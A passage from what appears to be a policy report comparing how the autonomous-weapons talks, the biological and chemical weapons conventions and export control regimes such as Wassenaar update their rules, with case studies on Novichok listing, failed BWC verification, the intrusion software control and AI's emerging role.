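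The resolutions have since become more specific. In 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). That text received 156 votes in favour. On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the review conference, the committee called on the parties to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained.

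These votes do not bind the CCW's parties, as those parties showed three weeks later. But the Assembly could open its own negotiations, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Supporters could also negotiate outside the UN, as states did for mines and cluster munitions.

The main argument for moving the talks out of the CCW is that opponents of a protocol have little reason to agree to one there. A separate process could set a deadline, decide by vote and meet for more than ten days a year. It could also cover police and border forces, whereas the CCW deals with armed conflict. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions led to the destruction of large stocks even though the largest military powers did not join.

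The argument for staying in the CCW is that the states most likely to build and use advanced autonomous weapons take part in it. 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The recent withdrawals from the mine ban suggest that this concern can become urgent when a country feels threatened. A separate treaty would also be harder to enforce through stigma than the mine ban, because violations would be harder to identify.

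But a CCW protocol would have the same gap if those governments declined to accept it. Staying in the CCW makes sense if the major powers are likely to join a text they helped to write, as the United States, Russia and China eventually did with Protocol V, but much less sense if they use the talks mainly to prevent one. The American proposal for a voluntary document and Russia's refusal to negotiate suggest that they are trying to prevent one, although neither government has left the talks.

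Another option lies inside the convention, where Article 8 lets a majority of the parties require the UN Secretary-General to call a conference on a new protocol. The seventy parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's drafts would be enough, but they might not all request a conference, because many of them wanted a consensus outcome. The conference would also immediately face the old dispute over whether it could adopt a protocol by vote.

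## Biological weapons: broad wording kept current by review conferences

The CCW needs a new protocol for each new kind of weapon. The 1972 BWC instead bans biological weapons by their intended purpose, without listing any germs. The parties have never amended the treaty, but at review conferences they have confirmed in writing that its original wording covers new science. This has kept the ban up to date for half a century, but it has not helped anyone find out who is breaking it.

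### A ban defined by purpose

In Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use these agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

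Arms control specialists call this a general-purpose criterion. According to Richard Guthrie's report *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), the ban covers everything relevant unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would struggle to give a peaceful reason for growing several tonnes.

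Synthetic biology, the design and construction of genetic material, is a good test of this wording. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University in New York announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA fragments they had bought by mail order. Nobody could have done that in 1972. To apply Article I to such a virus, a lawyer would ask three questions:

1. Is it a biological agent? Yes, because it infects cells just as natural poliovirus does.
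2. Does it matter that chemists made it? No. The article covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and in 1986 the parties confirmed that this also applies to agents.
3. Does this type and amount have a peaceful justification? A small sample for vaccine research does, but a tank of it attached to a sprayer does not.

The same questions apply to a virus that an AI model has designed. They would also apply to mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

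The wording is less clear about knowledge. A computer file with the sequence of a dangerous virus, or an AI model that could help someone design one, is not an agent or a toxin and could only loosely be called equipment. Article III forbids parties to help other states make biological weapons, and Article IV requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from making them. However, neither article specifies what a government should do about a model that answers biology questions for millions of people.

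Governments can also disagree about purpose. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. Critics replied that the convention's exemption for protective purposes covers agents and toxins but not weapons. The parties have never settled the question.

### How the parties agree on an additional understanding

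Article XII required only one review conference, to be held five years after the treaty took effect. The parties held it in 1980 and have continued to schedule more, for a total of nine so far. The article requires each review to take account of relevant scientific and technological developments.

An additional understanding is a statement of how the parties interpret an existing article, agreed at a review conference. It usually starts as a sentence in one government's working paper. A committee open to all parties then discusses the treaty article by article and prepares a draft. In 2011, for example, the committee's chairman attached a draft final document to his report. The draft's decisions and recommendations drew on working papers, discussions and proposals made in informal meetings (UN Geneva, 2011). The full conference adopts the final text by consensus. No parliament has to approve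 it, so it applies immediately.

These statements carry more legal weight than a political declaration but less than an amendment. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a decision by a conference of parties can count as such an agreement if the parties agreed on its substance, even if they adopted it by consensus. An additional understanding can therefore settle which of several possible meanings is correct, but it cannot create a duty that has no basis in the text.

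| Conference | What the parties agreed about Article I |
|---|---|
| 1980 | It had proved broad enough to cover recent scientific developments |
| 1986 | It covers artificially created agents, synthetic versions of toxins, and genetic engineering |
| 1991 | It rules out open-air experiments with harmful germs or toxins that have no peaceful justification |
| 1996 | Using biological weapons is effectively a violation, and the article covers applications of genome studies |
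| 2006 | It covers all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields of science |

The 1996 understanding on use filled the most obvious gap in Article I, which bans having biological weapons but does not mention using them. The drafters had left use to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans it in war, but many states had joined the protocol while reserving a right to retaliate in kind. Iran formally proposed adding "use" to the BWC's title and to Article I. An amendment would have applied only to the states that accepted it, and only after a majority of the parties had accepted it. Other governments also worried that amending Article I would imply that it had previously permitted use.

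The parties instead reaffirmed that any use of agents or toxins for non-peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation" of Article I, because nobody can use a biological weapon without first acquiring or keeping one. The conference ran from 25 November to 6 December 1996, so the parties agreed on this reading in less than two weeks, and it applied from the day they adopted it. No CCW protocol has been agreed and taken effect nearly as quickly. But the BWC parties had an easier task, since they were only confirming what nearly all of them already believed, while agreeing on Protocol IV meant persuading the United States to give up a weapon that its army was about to buy.

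The method also depends on consensus. The 2001 conference ended without a final declaration, and the 2022 conference could not agree on an article-by-article review, so the last full set of understandings dates from 2016. The 2006 wording is broad enough to include AI, so the lack of newer understandings has not left any new technology outside the ban. But the parties have not jointly stated how the treaty applies to AI-designed organisms or to the software that designs them.

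Governments and the treaty's small support unit inform these conferences of recent scientific advances mainly through written summaries, and diplomats decide which advances to mention. From 2018 to 2020, the parties' programme also included an annual two-day meeting of experts on science and technology, according to a planning document from the United Nations (2019). The experts could discuss new developments but could not make decisions. The CWC, by contrast, has a permanent Scientific Advisory Board.

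### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and was one of its three depositary governments, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. Biopreparat, founded in the early 1970s, posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Together with the military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

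In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the incident with Moscow in 1980, while the first review conference was meeting, but had no right to inspect the site. The conference then declared Article I sufficiently comprehensive. This was correct, since the article plainly prohibited the Soviet weapons programme, but it had not stopped the programme.

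Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as evidence that the treaty relied too much on states' own reports, and concludes that international agreements on AI will probably need effective verification.

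Many people feared that biological weapons would become widespread. They did not, and in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie gives the BWC much of the credit. He may be right, but it is hard to separate the treaty's influence from the drawbacks of the weapons themselves. Germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed.

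A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Russia tried both in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief said she knew of no such programme, and the Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. Russia repeated its allegations in papers to BWC meetings in 2023, and the American and Ukrainian delegations rebutted them again, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A false accusation can circulate for years because the BWC has no inspectors to examine the laboratories and publish their findings.

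### Annual declarations

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and related research. In 1991 they added national laws, vaccine factories, defensive research programmes and any past work on offensive weapons. The reports are a political commitment, and no one checks them.

Participation has been poor. Only a few dozen governments reported in the early years, and more than half of the parties did not report in a single year until the 2020s. The reports can still be useful, because other governments can compare a country's description of its laboratories with their own intelligence. But the Soviet Union submitted reports in the late 1980s while Biopreparat was making weapons, so even full participation would not have revealed the largest violation in the treaty's history.

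### The verification protocol of 2001

The 1991 conference also asked government experts to examine whether verification was scientifically possible. They met in 1992 and 1993 and studied 21 measures, including satellite images, declarations, sampling and inspections. They found that no single measure would be enough, but some combinations could make it easier to judge whether a state was complying.

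A special conference in September 1994 set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol, and talks began in January 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and accept occasional visits to them, and it would have created an international organisation to investigate suspected violations.

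On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the text and that redrafting could not save it. The United States made three main arguments:

- The protocol would not catch cheaters. Equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, and a state could clean up or hide a small laboratory before inspectors arrived.
- Visits would put the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence programmes at risk.
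- Other governments would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment.

Supporters, including many of America's European allies, replied that verification could be worthwhile without catching every violation. Cheating would be harder for a state that had to declare its facilities and receive visitors, and a false declaration would itself be evidence against it. They added that the text let a host government restrict what visitors saw, and that companies already operated under chemical weapons inspections.

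The Soviet case gives some support to both sides. Biopreparat was a huge organisation with a convincing civilian purpose, and routine visits might have found only vaccine research. But American and British experts who toured four of its institutes in January 1991 saw equipment that did not fit the official explanations, partly because Pasechnik had told them what to look for. Visits therefore seem most useful for following up other evidence, which is an argument for investigations on request. The American rejection ended the plans for these as well as for routine visits.

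Several other governments, including China and Iran, also objected to the compromise text, particularly on export controls, and the American decision spared them from saying whether they would have accepted it. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the other parties were so angry that they suspended the meeting for a year. The protocol had collapsed 6 years and 10 months after the group received its mandate, and no state ever signed it. The parties then avoided formal work on verification for two decades.

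### The working group and its two proposed bodies

The Ninth Review Conference created a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention in December 2022. It covers seven subjects, from national laws to verification. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, the largest share of the group's 60 meeting days, ten days, went to compliance and verification. The conference also asked the group to recommend how to set up two new bodies, which the parties call mechanisms.

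The science and technology mechanism would review new research and advise the parties. Under the 2026 drafts, a large Review Group would report every year and compile its findings for each review conference. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would work alongside it, and temporary groups could study urgent subjects.

The cooperation mechanism would help countries obtain equipment, training and other assistance under Article X, which promises parties access to biology for peaceful purposes. Each party currently decides for itself what that promise requires (*BWC Article X*, 2025). Many developing countries care at least as much about this mechanism as about the scientific one, so negotiators have kept the two texts parallel.

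The group came close to approving both mechanisms in December 2024. Its Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, proposed a special conference to set them up in 2025. On the evening of 12 December, Russia said that the 2022 mandate did not allow this. In a speech the next morning, reproduced in CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024), Meyer complained that the group was now being told to finish every item on its agenda first, and that the mechanisms would at best "be born old". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, disagreed with Russia's reading of the conference's decision.

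Iran also wanted the parties to approve all the measures together, but it had said so openly during the talks. CBW Events' *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (2024) treats this as a real disagreement about substance, whereas Russia seemed to be using procedure to prevent discussion. Iran's position has some logic, since a government that wants binding verification loses bargaining power once other governments get the parts they want. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) insisted it supported the working group and listed its own proposals for mobile medical units and a procedure for investigating alleged violations.

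The rules allow the parties to vote, but they have never done so. France prepared a declaration calling for a special conference, which a majority of parties could have required. That conference would still have had to decide whether to adopt the mechanisms over Russia's objection. Most governments hesitate to vote because they may be in the minority next time. A few days later, the parties had trouble finding a chair for their annual meeting and used about 25 minutes of the three days they had paid for.

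Progress resumed in August 2025 with a single draft covering all seven subjects. By the end of the session in August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal talks. The remaining disagreements involved Russia, Iran and other countries.

| Government | What it resisted or demanded in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Tied rules for the science mechanism to the principle of consensus, and objected to observers' right to speak |
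| Iran | Wanted firmer wording on cooperation, including a duty to report on it |
| United States | Opposed wording on geographic and gender balance among experts, and on accepting money from donors outside the treaty |
| United States | Wanted future verification talks to cover only Articles I and II, which ban weapons and require states to destroy them |

Some of these disputes were about single words. According to a United Nations transcript of the last meeting in August, the draft said that an advisory group "should" write a report on cooperation, but the United States wanted "may" and Iran asked for "will". Countries disagree more deeply about export controls. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, while exporters want to keep the final decision. The same dispute divided negotiators in 2001.

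The argument over consensus will determine how useful the science mechanism is. If all the experts have to agree before they can report, one government's nominee could suppress an unwelcome finding. Some delegates suggested reports that set out each side's view, which would prevent this but might give diplomats little guidance. A draft clause discussed in August would have each review conference decide whether to renew the mechanism. Since those conferences act by consensus, one state could close it by withholding agreement. Others wanted it to continue until a conference decided to end it, in which case any state could block its closure.

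On verification, the draft would only create another working group, which would start by discussing what to verify. The United States objects to saying that any future arrangements must be legally binding, while some other governments argue that no voluntary system could work. If the Tenth Review Conference approves the group in 2027, it will begin work 26 years after the last negotiations failed.

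### AI and the December 2026 session

AI has made the lack of scientific advice a more urgent problem. In opening the August session, Meyer mentioned recent reports of AI being used to design viruses unlike any seen in nature. He said this created both security problems and medical opportunities, and warned of a gap between what the technology could do and governments' ability to understand and control it.

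The United States has mostly presented AI as a way to enforce the treaty. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to develop an AI system for verifying compliance. In August 2026 American and German officials held an event in Geneva on using AI to implement the convention. AI could plausibly help analysts compare declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images. It could not determine what a sealed laboratory is doing. The parties would also still have to agree on what information to share and who may act on it.

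Governments are also getting technical advice from companies. The UN disarmament office's programme for the August session included a briefing by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on what current models can and cannot do in biology. The organiser, a Swiss research institute, wrote that the most advanced models were beginning to make biological misuse easier to plan and carry out. Companies know their own models best, but they have a commercial interest in how governments judge the risk. A permanent scientific body could ask them for evidence and compare their answers.

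The working group opened its last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video address, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week and said AI was making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The parties are due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference at their annual meeting, scheduled for 14 to 16 December.

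Bencini warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. Guthrie himself suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no article on cooperation and would therefore avoid the argument about balancing the two mechanisms. Even an agreed report would not set anything up by itself. Meyer told the group to find measures that the 2027 conference could put into effect at once, because anything left for the following conference would wait until 2032.

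## Chemical weapons: changing the list of controlled chemicals

Like the BWC, the CWC defines its ban by purpose, but it also has inspectors, who need to know which laboratories and factories to visit. They rely on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The parties have changed the schedules only once, in November 2019, after a nerve agent missing from them poisoned several people in England.

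### What listing a chemical changes

OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) reproduces the statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Using an unlisted poison as a weapon is just as illegal as using a listed one. Listing determines how closely the OPCW monitors people who work with a chemical.

The drafters chose which chemicals to list based on their toxicity, history in warfare and commercial value, according to the Indian National Authority CWC's *Fundamental Provisions*. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no known uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedule 2 chemicals have peaceful uses in smaller quantities, and Schedule 3 chemicals are common in industry.

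OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out the rules for Schedule 1 chemicals, which are the strictest. A government must declare a new facility at least 180 days before work begins there, agree with the OPCW on how inspections will run, and accept a first inspection. Each year it reports what the facility did and what it plans to do. It may send the chemicals only to other parties and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and it must notify the OPCW of each transfer. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine do not have to declare the work.

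### The short procedure and the long one

Any party can propose a change to the schedules under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*. The procedure has six steps:

1. The party sends its text to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes it to all the other parties.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates what the change would mean for the convention.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends adopting or rejecting it.
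4. The parties have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, it becomes final.
5. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, decides at its next session. It can do so by a two-thirds vote.
6. The Director-General notifies the parties of an approved change, which normally takes effect for all of them 180 days later.

A single objection can therefore delay a change but cannot stop it. If nobody objects, the process takes about a year, with up to 90 days for the recommendation, 90 for objections and 180 before the change takes effect.

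Amending the main text is much harder.

| | Full amendment | Change to the schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Getting it considered | One third of the parties must support a special conference within 30 days | The Executive Council must examine it |
| Approval | A majority of all parties, with none voting against | No objection within 90 days, or a decision by the Conference |
| Ratification | By every state that voted in favour | None |
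| Entry into force | 30 days after the last required ratification | 180 days after notification |

The convention has 193 parties, so a full amendment needs at least 97 votes in favour and none against. Every government that votes for it must then ratify it, so a delay in one country's parliament could hold it up for years.

The drafters limited the short procedure to administrative and technical matters. They also excluded the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory. A government that accepted those intrusive rules in 1993 can be sure a two-thirds majority will not rewrite them.

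### Four decades without a proposal

Novichok is a collective name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed from the 1970s. Russia denies ever researching or producing them. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the CWC negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new kind of poison. The first Schedule 1 therefore omitted some of the most dangerous nerve agents then known.

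On 4 March 2018 an attacker used one of these agents in Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Both survived. In June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

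Guatemala asked in early April whether the incident might lead to a change in the schedules. Two weeks later Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft such a change. But only a formal request from a party could start the procedure, as Kelle (2022) points out in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made that request on 16 October 2018, proposing two broad families of Novichoks. Russia submitted a rival package of five elements on 29 November.

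The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus in January 2019, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision. In February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that its fifth element did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April Russia objected to the recommendation of the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package. Burundi's objection kept the Russian package from lapsing, so both proposals went to the Conference in November, which gave the two sides seven months to bargain.

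| Date | Event | Days since the joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Joint proposal | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | Director-General's evaluation | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council's recommendation | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Objections by Russia and Burundi | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | Adoption by the Conference | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | Notification of the parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | Entry into force | 600 |

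Adoption took about 13 months from the first formal proposal, and entry into force took another six. Counting from Russia's recommendation in April 2018 would add six months, but that recommendation asked the staff to prepare a text, and the staff had no power to propose one. The objections delayed the change by about eight months, since an unopposed change would have taken effect in October 2019.

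This process was quick compared with the wait before it. More than 40 years passed between the first work on Novichoks and their listing, and the schedules had been in force for over 21 years before anyone proposed adding them. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a standing panel of independent experts, considered the reports in 2011 but found no information it could verify. The governments that knew more did not share what they knew. A fast procedure could not solve that problem, because it starts only when a government is willing to say publicly what it knows.

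### Why both proposals passed

In April 2019 Russia offered to merge the two texts, but the three Western sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the fifth element of its proposal, and on 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. No delegation asked to speak, and the chair approved both with one fall of the gavel, according to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), an eyewitness report for a network of campaign groups.

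Both chemical families that the sponsors had proposed were added in full. Two of the four remaining elements of Russia's proposal already fell within those families. The other two added one more Novichok and a separate group of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. Because the list now also included an American discovery, Russia could present the change as a general update rather than a judgement on the Soviet programme.

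The wording also helped, because Russia could accept the decisions without admitting anything. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on the joint proposal, mentions Salisbury and Amesbury but blames nobody, and neither decision contains the word "Novichok". Russia may also have had little to declare, because governments need not declare facilities they have already dismantled. In April 2018 it had announced that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, the agents were first developed.

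The change also took no lawful weapon away from anyone. The Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, so the chemical industry had little reason to object. Russia alone could not have blocked the joint proposal if two thirds of the voting states wanted it. States had shown in June 2018 that they were prepared to vote despite opposition from Russia and others, when they gave the OPCW power to identify the users of chemical weapons. By dropping one element of its own proposal, Russia got the other four onto the list and avoided a likely defeat.

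### The limits of a list

Kelle estimates that the joint proposal's families cover about 300 billion theoretically possible chemicals, whereas the matching Russian entries covered seven. Russia complained that such broad families might include substances that are not especially toxic. That is a real drawback, but narrow entries are easier to evade, so Costanzi and Koblentz wanted the parties to add more families. Another drawback of broad families is that customs officers without training in chemistry cannot easily tell whether a substance belongs to one.

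On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW ran tests and found a nerve agent that was related to the newly listed ones but was not covered by any schedule, even by the broad entries. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

The poisoning was illegal even though the agent was not on the list, and listing it would not have identified the poisoner. In October 2021, 45 states used the convention's consultation procedure to ask Russia what it had done to investigate. Russia sent a long set of documents that did not answer their questions, and it accused four European governments of misusing the treaty. The states could have asked for a challenge inspection but did not. A more complete list helps inspectors who monitor declared laboratories, but it helps little when a government will not cooperate.

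### The vote of 2021

Two years after the Novichok decision, the parties settled by vote whether police may use chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as strong anaesthetics. The CWC permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, and some governments thought this covered such chemicals. In October 2002, Russian special forces released them as an aerosol to end a siege at a Moscow theatre. The hostages were freed, but 125 people died from the effects, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*.

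Australia published a paper on the problem in 2014 and later prepared a draft decision with Switzerland and the United States. The Conference adopted it on 1 December 2021. The decision, OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), states that spraying these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It adds nothing to the schedules and does not apply to other permitted uses, such as medicine. Because the understanding depends on current science, the Conference also asked the Scientific Advisory Board to keep reviewing the subject and report at least at every review conference.

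The vote was 85 in favour and 10 against, with 33 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds requirement, so the decision passed easily, but it would have fallen one vote short if they had counted.

The decision would have failed under consensus because Russia, the only state known to have used these chemicals on a large scale, firmly opposed it. Voting gave the other parties a public standard for judging any future use and removed policing as an excuse for developing such weapons.

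But the decision has less authority than one adopted by consensus, because ten parties rejected this reading of the treaty. South Korea said the decision created no obligations. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that it contradicted the convention and did not specify which of some 10,000 substances it covered. Russia is therefore unlikely to consider itself bound, although the sponsors were most worried about Russia's conduct.

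Voting also made it harder to agree on other matters. After the 2018 vote on identifying users of chemical weapons, the parties could not agree on the OPCW's budget by consensus, and that year's review conference ended without an agreed report. By 2021 the Conference was holding four roll-call votes in one session, including one on the budget. Quinn (2021) reports in *OPCW*, a summary of the session, that several states abstained because they objected to deciding without consensus. The budget still passed, by 102 votes to 12.

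### Scientific advice and artificial intelligence

The Scientific Advisory Board contributed to both decisions. In July 2018 it suggested that the parties consider listing new nerve agents. Its warning that aerosolised anaesthetics have a very low margin of safety became the main scientific argument for the 2021 understanding. However, the Board can only advise, and under Article XV neither it nor the Director-General can propose a change to the schedules.

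The Board has followed AI for more than a decade, and in 2025 a temporary group of 15 experts spent a year studying it. Its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that AI is already speeding up the design of chemicals and could reduce the time and expertise needed to make toxic ones. The experts were also concerned about remotely operated automated laboratories. If a weapons project needs fewer specialists on site, some of the signs that inspectors and intelligence agencies look for could change.

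The group made 16 recommendations. It wants the OPCW to:

- draw up warning signs of AI misuse for national authorities
- contact companies that offer chemical design tools to the public without checking who uses them
- hire data scientists
- use AI to convert declarations into searchable records, with staff checking the results
- use AI to anticipate threats that the schedules do not yet cover.

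The last of these could shorten the longest delay in the Novichok case, the years when the OPCW had no reliable information about agents that some governments already knew about. A government would still have to make the proposal. The experts also doubted that their own findings would stay current, and concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient". They suggested regular staff assessments, expert meetings or a standing focus group, but left the choice to the OPCW.

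## Export control lists: yearly updates without a treaty

The export control regimes have no formal procedure like the CWC's for changing their lists, because the lists are not binding. Members revise the lists almost every year and then write the changes into their own laws, usually within about a year. Since 2022, however, Russia has used the consensus rule to keep important new technologies off the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, and the United States and its allies have started to control their export without a joint decision.

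### Members, experts and national law

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom, a Cold War committee through which Western states restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes* that the new arrangement no longer targeted a common adversary, and Russia was a founding member. Its members aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods anywhere in the world. The arrangement had 33 founding members and now has 42, according to *General Debate Statement* (2026), a speech by Molnár, the head of its secretariat.

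The Australia Group controls materials and equipment for making chemical and biological weapons. Australia proposed it in 1985, after a UN investigation found that the makers of chemical weapons used in the Iran-Iraq War had bought ingredients and equipment from several Western states. Its members are 42 countries and the European Union, but not Russia or China. Companies need a licence to export the items on the group's lists, which are separate from the CWC's schedules of what governments must declare to inspectors.

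In the Wassenaar Arrangement, an Experts Group of technical specialists works on the lists during the year, and a plenary meeting of all members normally approves the changes in December. Other bodies deal with general policy and with licensing and enforcement.

Members all examine exports of the goods on the shared list, but each judges applications for itself, so they may reach different decisions. In 2018 China's largest chipmaker ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, but the Netherlands could still approve the sale. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), the United States reportedly had to lobby the Dutch government to refuse a licence.

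The lists also influence countries outside the groups. The Australia Group (2026) says many non-members use its lists in their own export controls, and the Wassenaar secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries. A government with few technical experts can copy a list that specialists from dozens of countries have already checked.

### One item from proposal to licence

Software for designing gate-all-around transistors is a typical example. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on every side, so engineers can make them smaller without losing control of the current. The software went through five steps:

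1. A member proposed a control. Members keep their proposals confidential, so the date is not public.
2. Specialists negotiated the wording, including which kinds of design software it should cover.
3. The members agreed on the control in December 2021. The pandemic had prevented a plenary that year, so they decided without one.
4. The US government published its rule in August 2022, along with controls on three other technologies, as KPMG's *U.S. revision of CCL and EAR to implement controls on technologies* (2022) reported. The licence requirement for this software began on 14 October.
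5. The European Commission adopted the change for the EU on 21 October 2022 and published it on 11 January 2023. It applied from the next day.

The licence requirement took effect for American companies about ten months after the joint decision, and for European companies after about thirteen months. By contrast, the CCW protocols on lasers, mines and explosive remnants of war each took more than two and a half years to enter into force after adoption.

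A government can move faster when it wants to. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, enacted some of the Wassenaar decisions made about five months earlier, in December 2018. It started with new technologies it considered essential to national security and left the remaining decisions for later.

### The intrusion software control

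The yearly routine also makes it easy to adopt a bad definition. The controls of December 2013 on tools for penetrating computer networks, which companies protested against, are an example. The Wassenaar members based them on the term "intrusion software", which they defined as software that avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and that also does at least one of two things:

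- It extracts data, or changes data belonging to the system or its user.
- It changes the normal path a program follows so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The drafters controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop would not need a licence. But the definition of intrusion software also covers much of the code that security researchers write to show that a flaw is real. Researchers may need to send this code, with an explanation of how it works, to a software company in another country so that the company can fix the flaw.

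The EU added the 2013 text to its list at the end of 2014. The United States asked for public comments first, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The US proposal required a licence for every destination except Canada, and the only exception was for exports to or on behalf of the US government. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Proposes Significant New Export Controls on Cybersecurity*, the proposal also covered "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

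The Bureau of Industry and Security received 264 comments. Researchers objected that waiting for permission to report a flaw would leave it open to attackers. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, so a company might have needed a licence for a conversation within its own security team. Google warned that it might have to apply for tens of thousands of licences.

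The bureau did not put the proposal into effect, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the control. They made little progress that year. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and software that only installs updates with the owner's permission. They also narrowed the wording on operating intrusion software to "command and control". The United States enacted the revised control in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

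The first definition failed because it described what the code does, and attackers and defenders use code that does the same things. The 2017 exemptions depend on why people exchange the technology, much as the BWC distinguishes vaccine research from weapons work by purpose. These exemptions protect researchers better, but an exporter can lie about purpose more easily than about a technical measurement.

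American researchers found the problem before the rule applied to them because their government had asked for comments. European governments had already enacted the same text. The public consultation delayed the US control but gave the members the evidence they needed to correct the list.

### The computer performance limit

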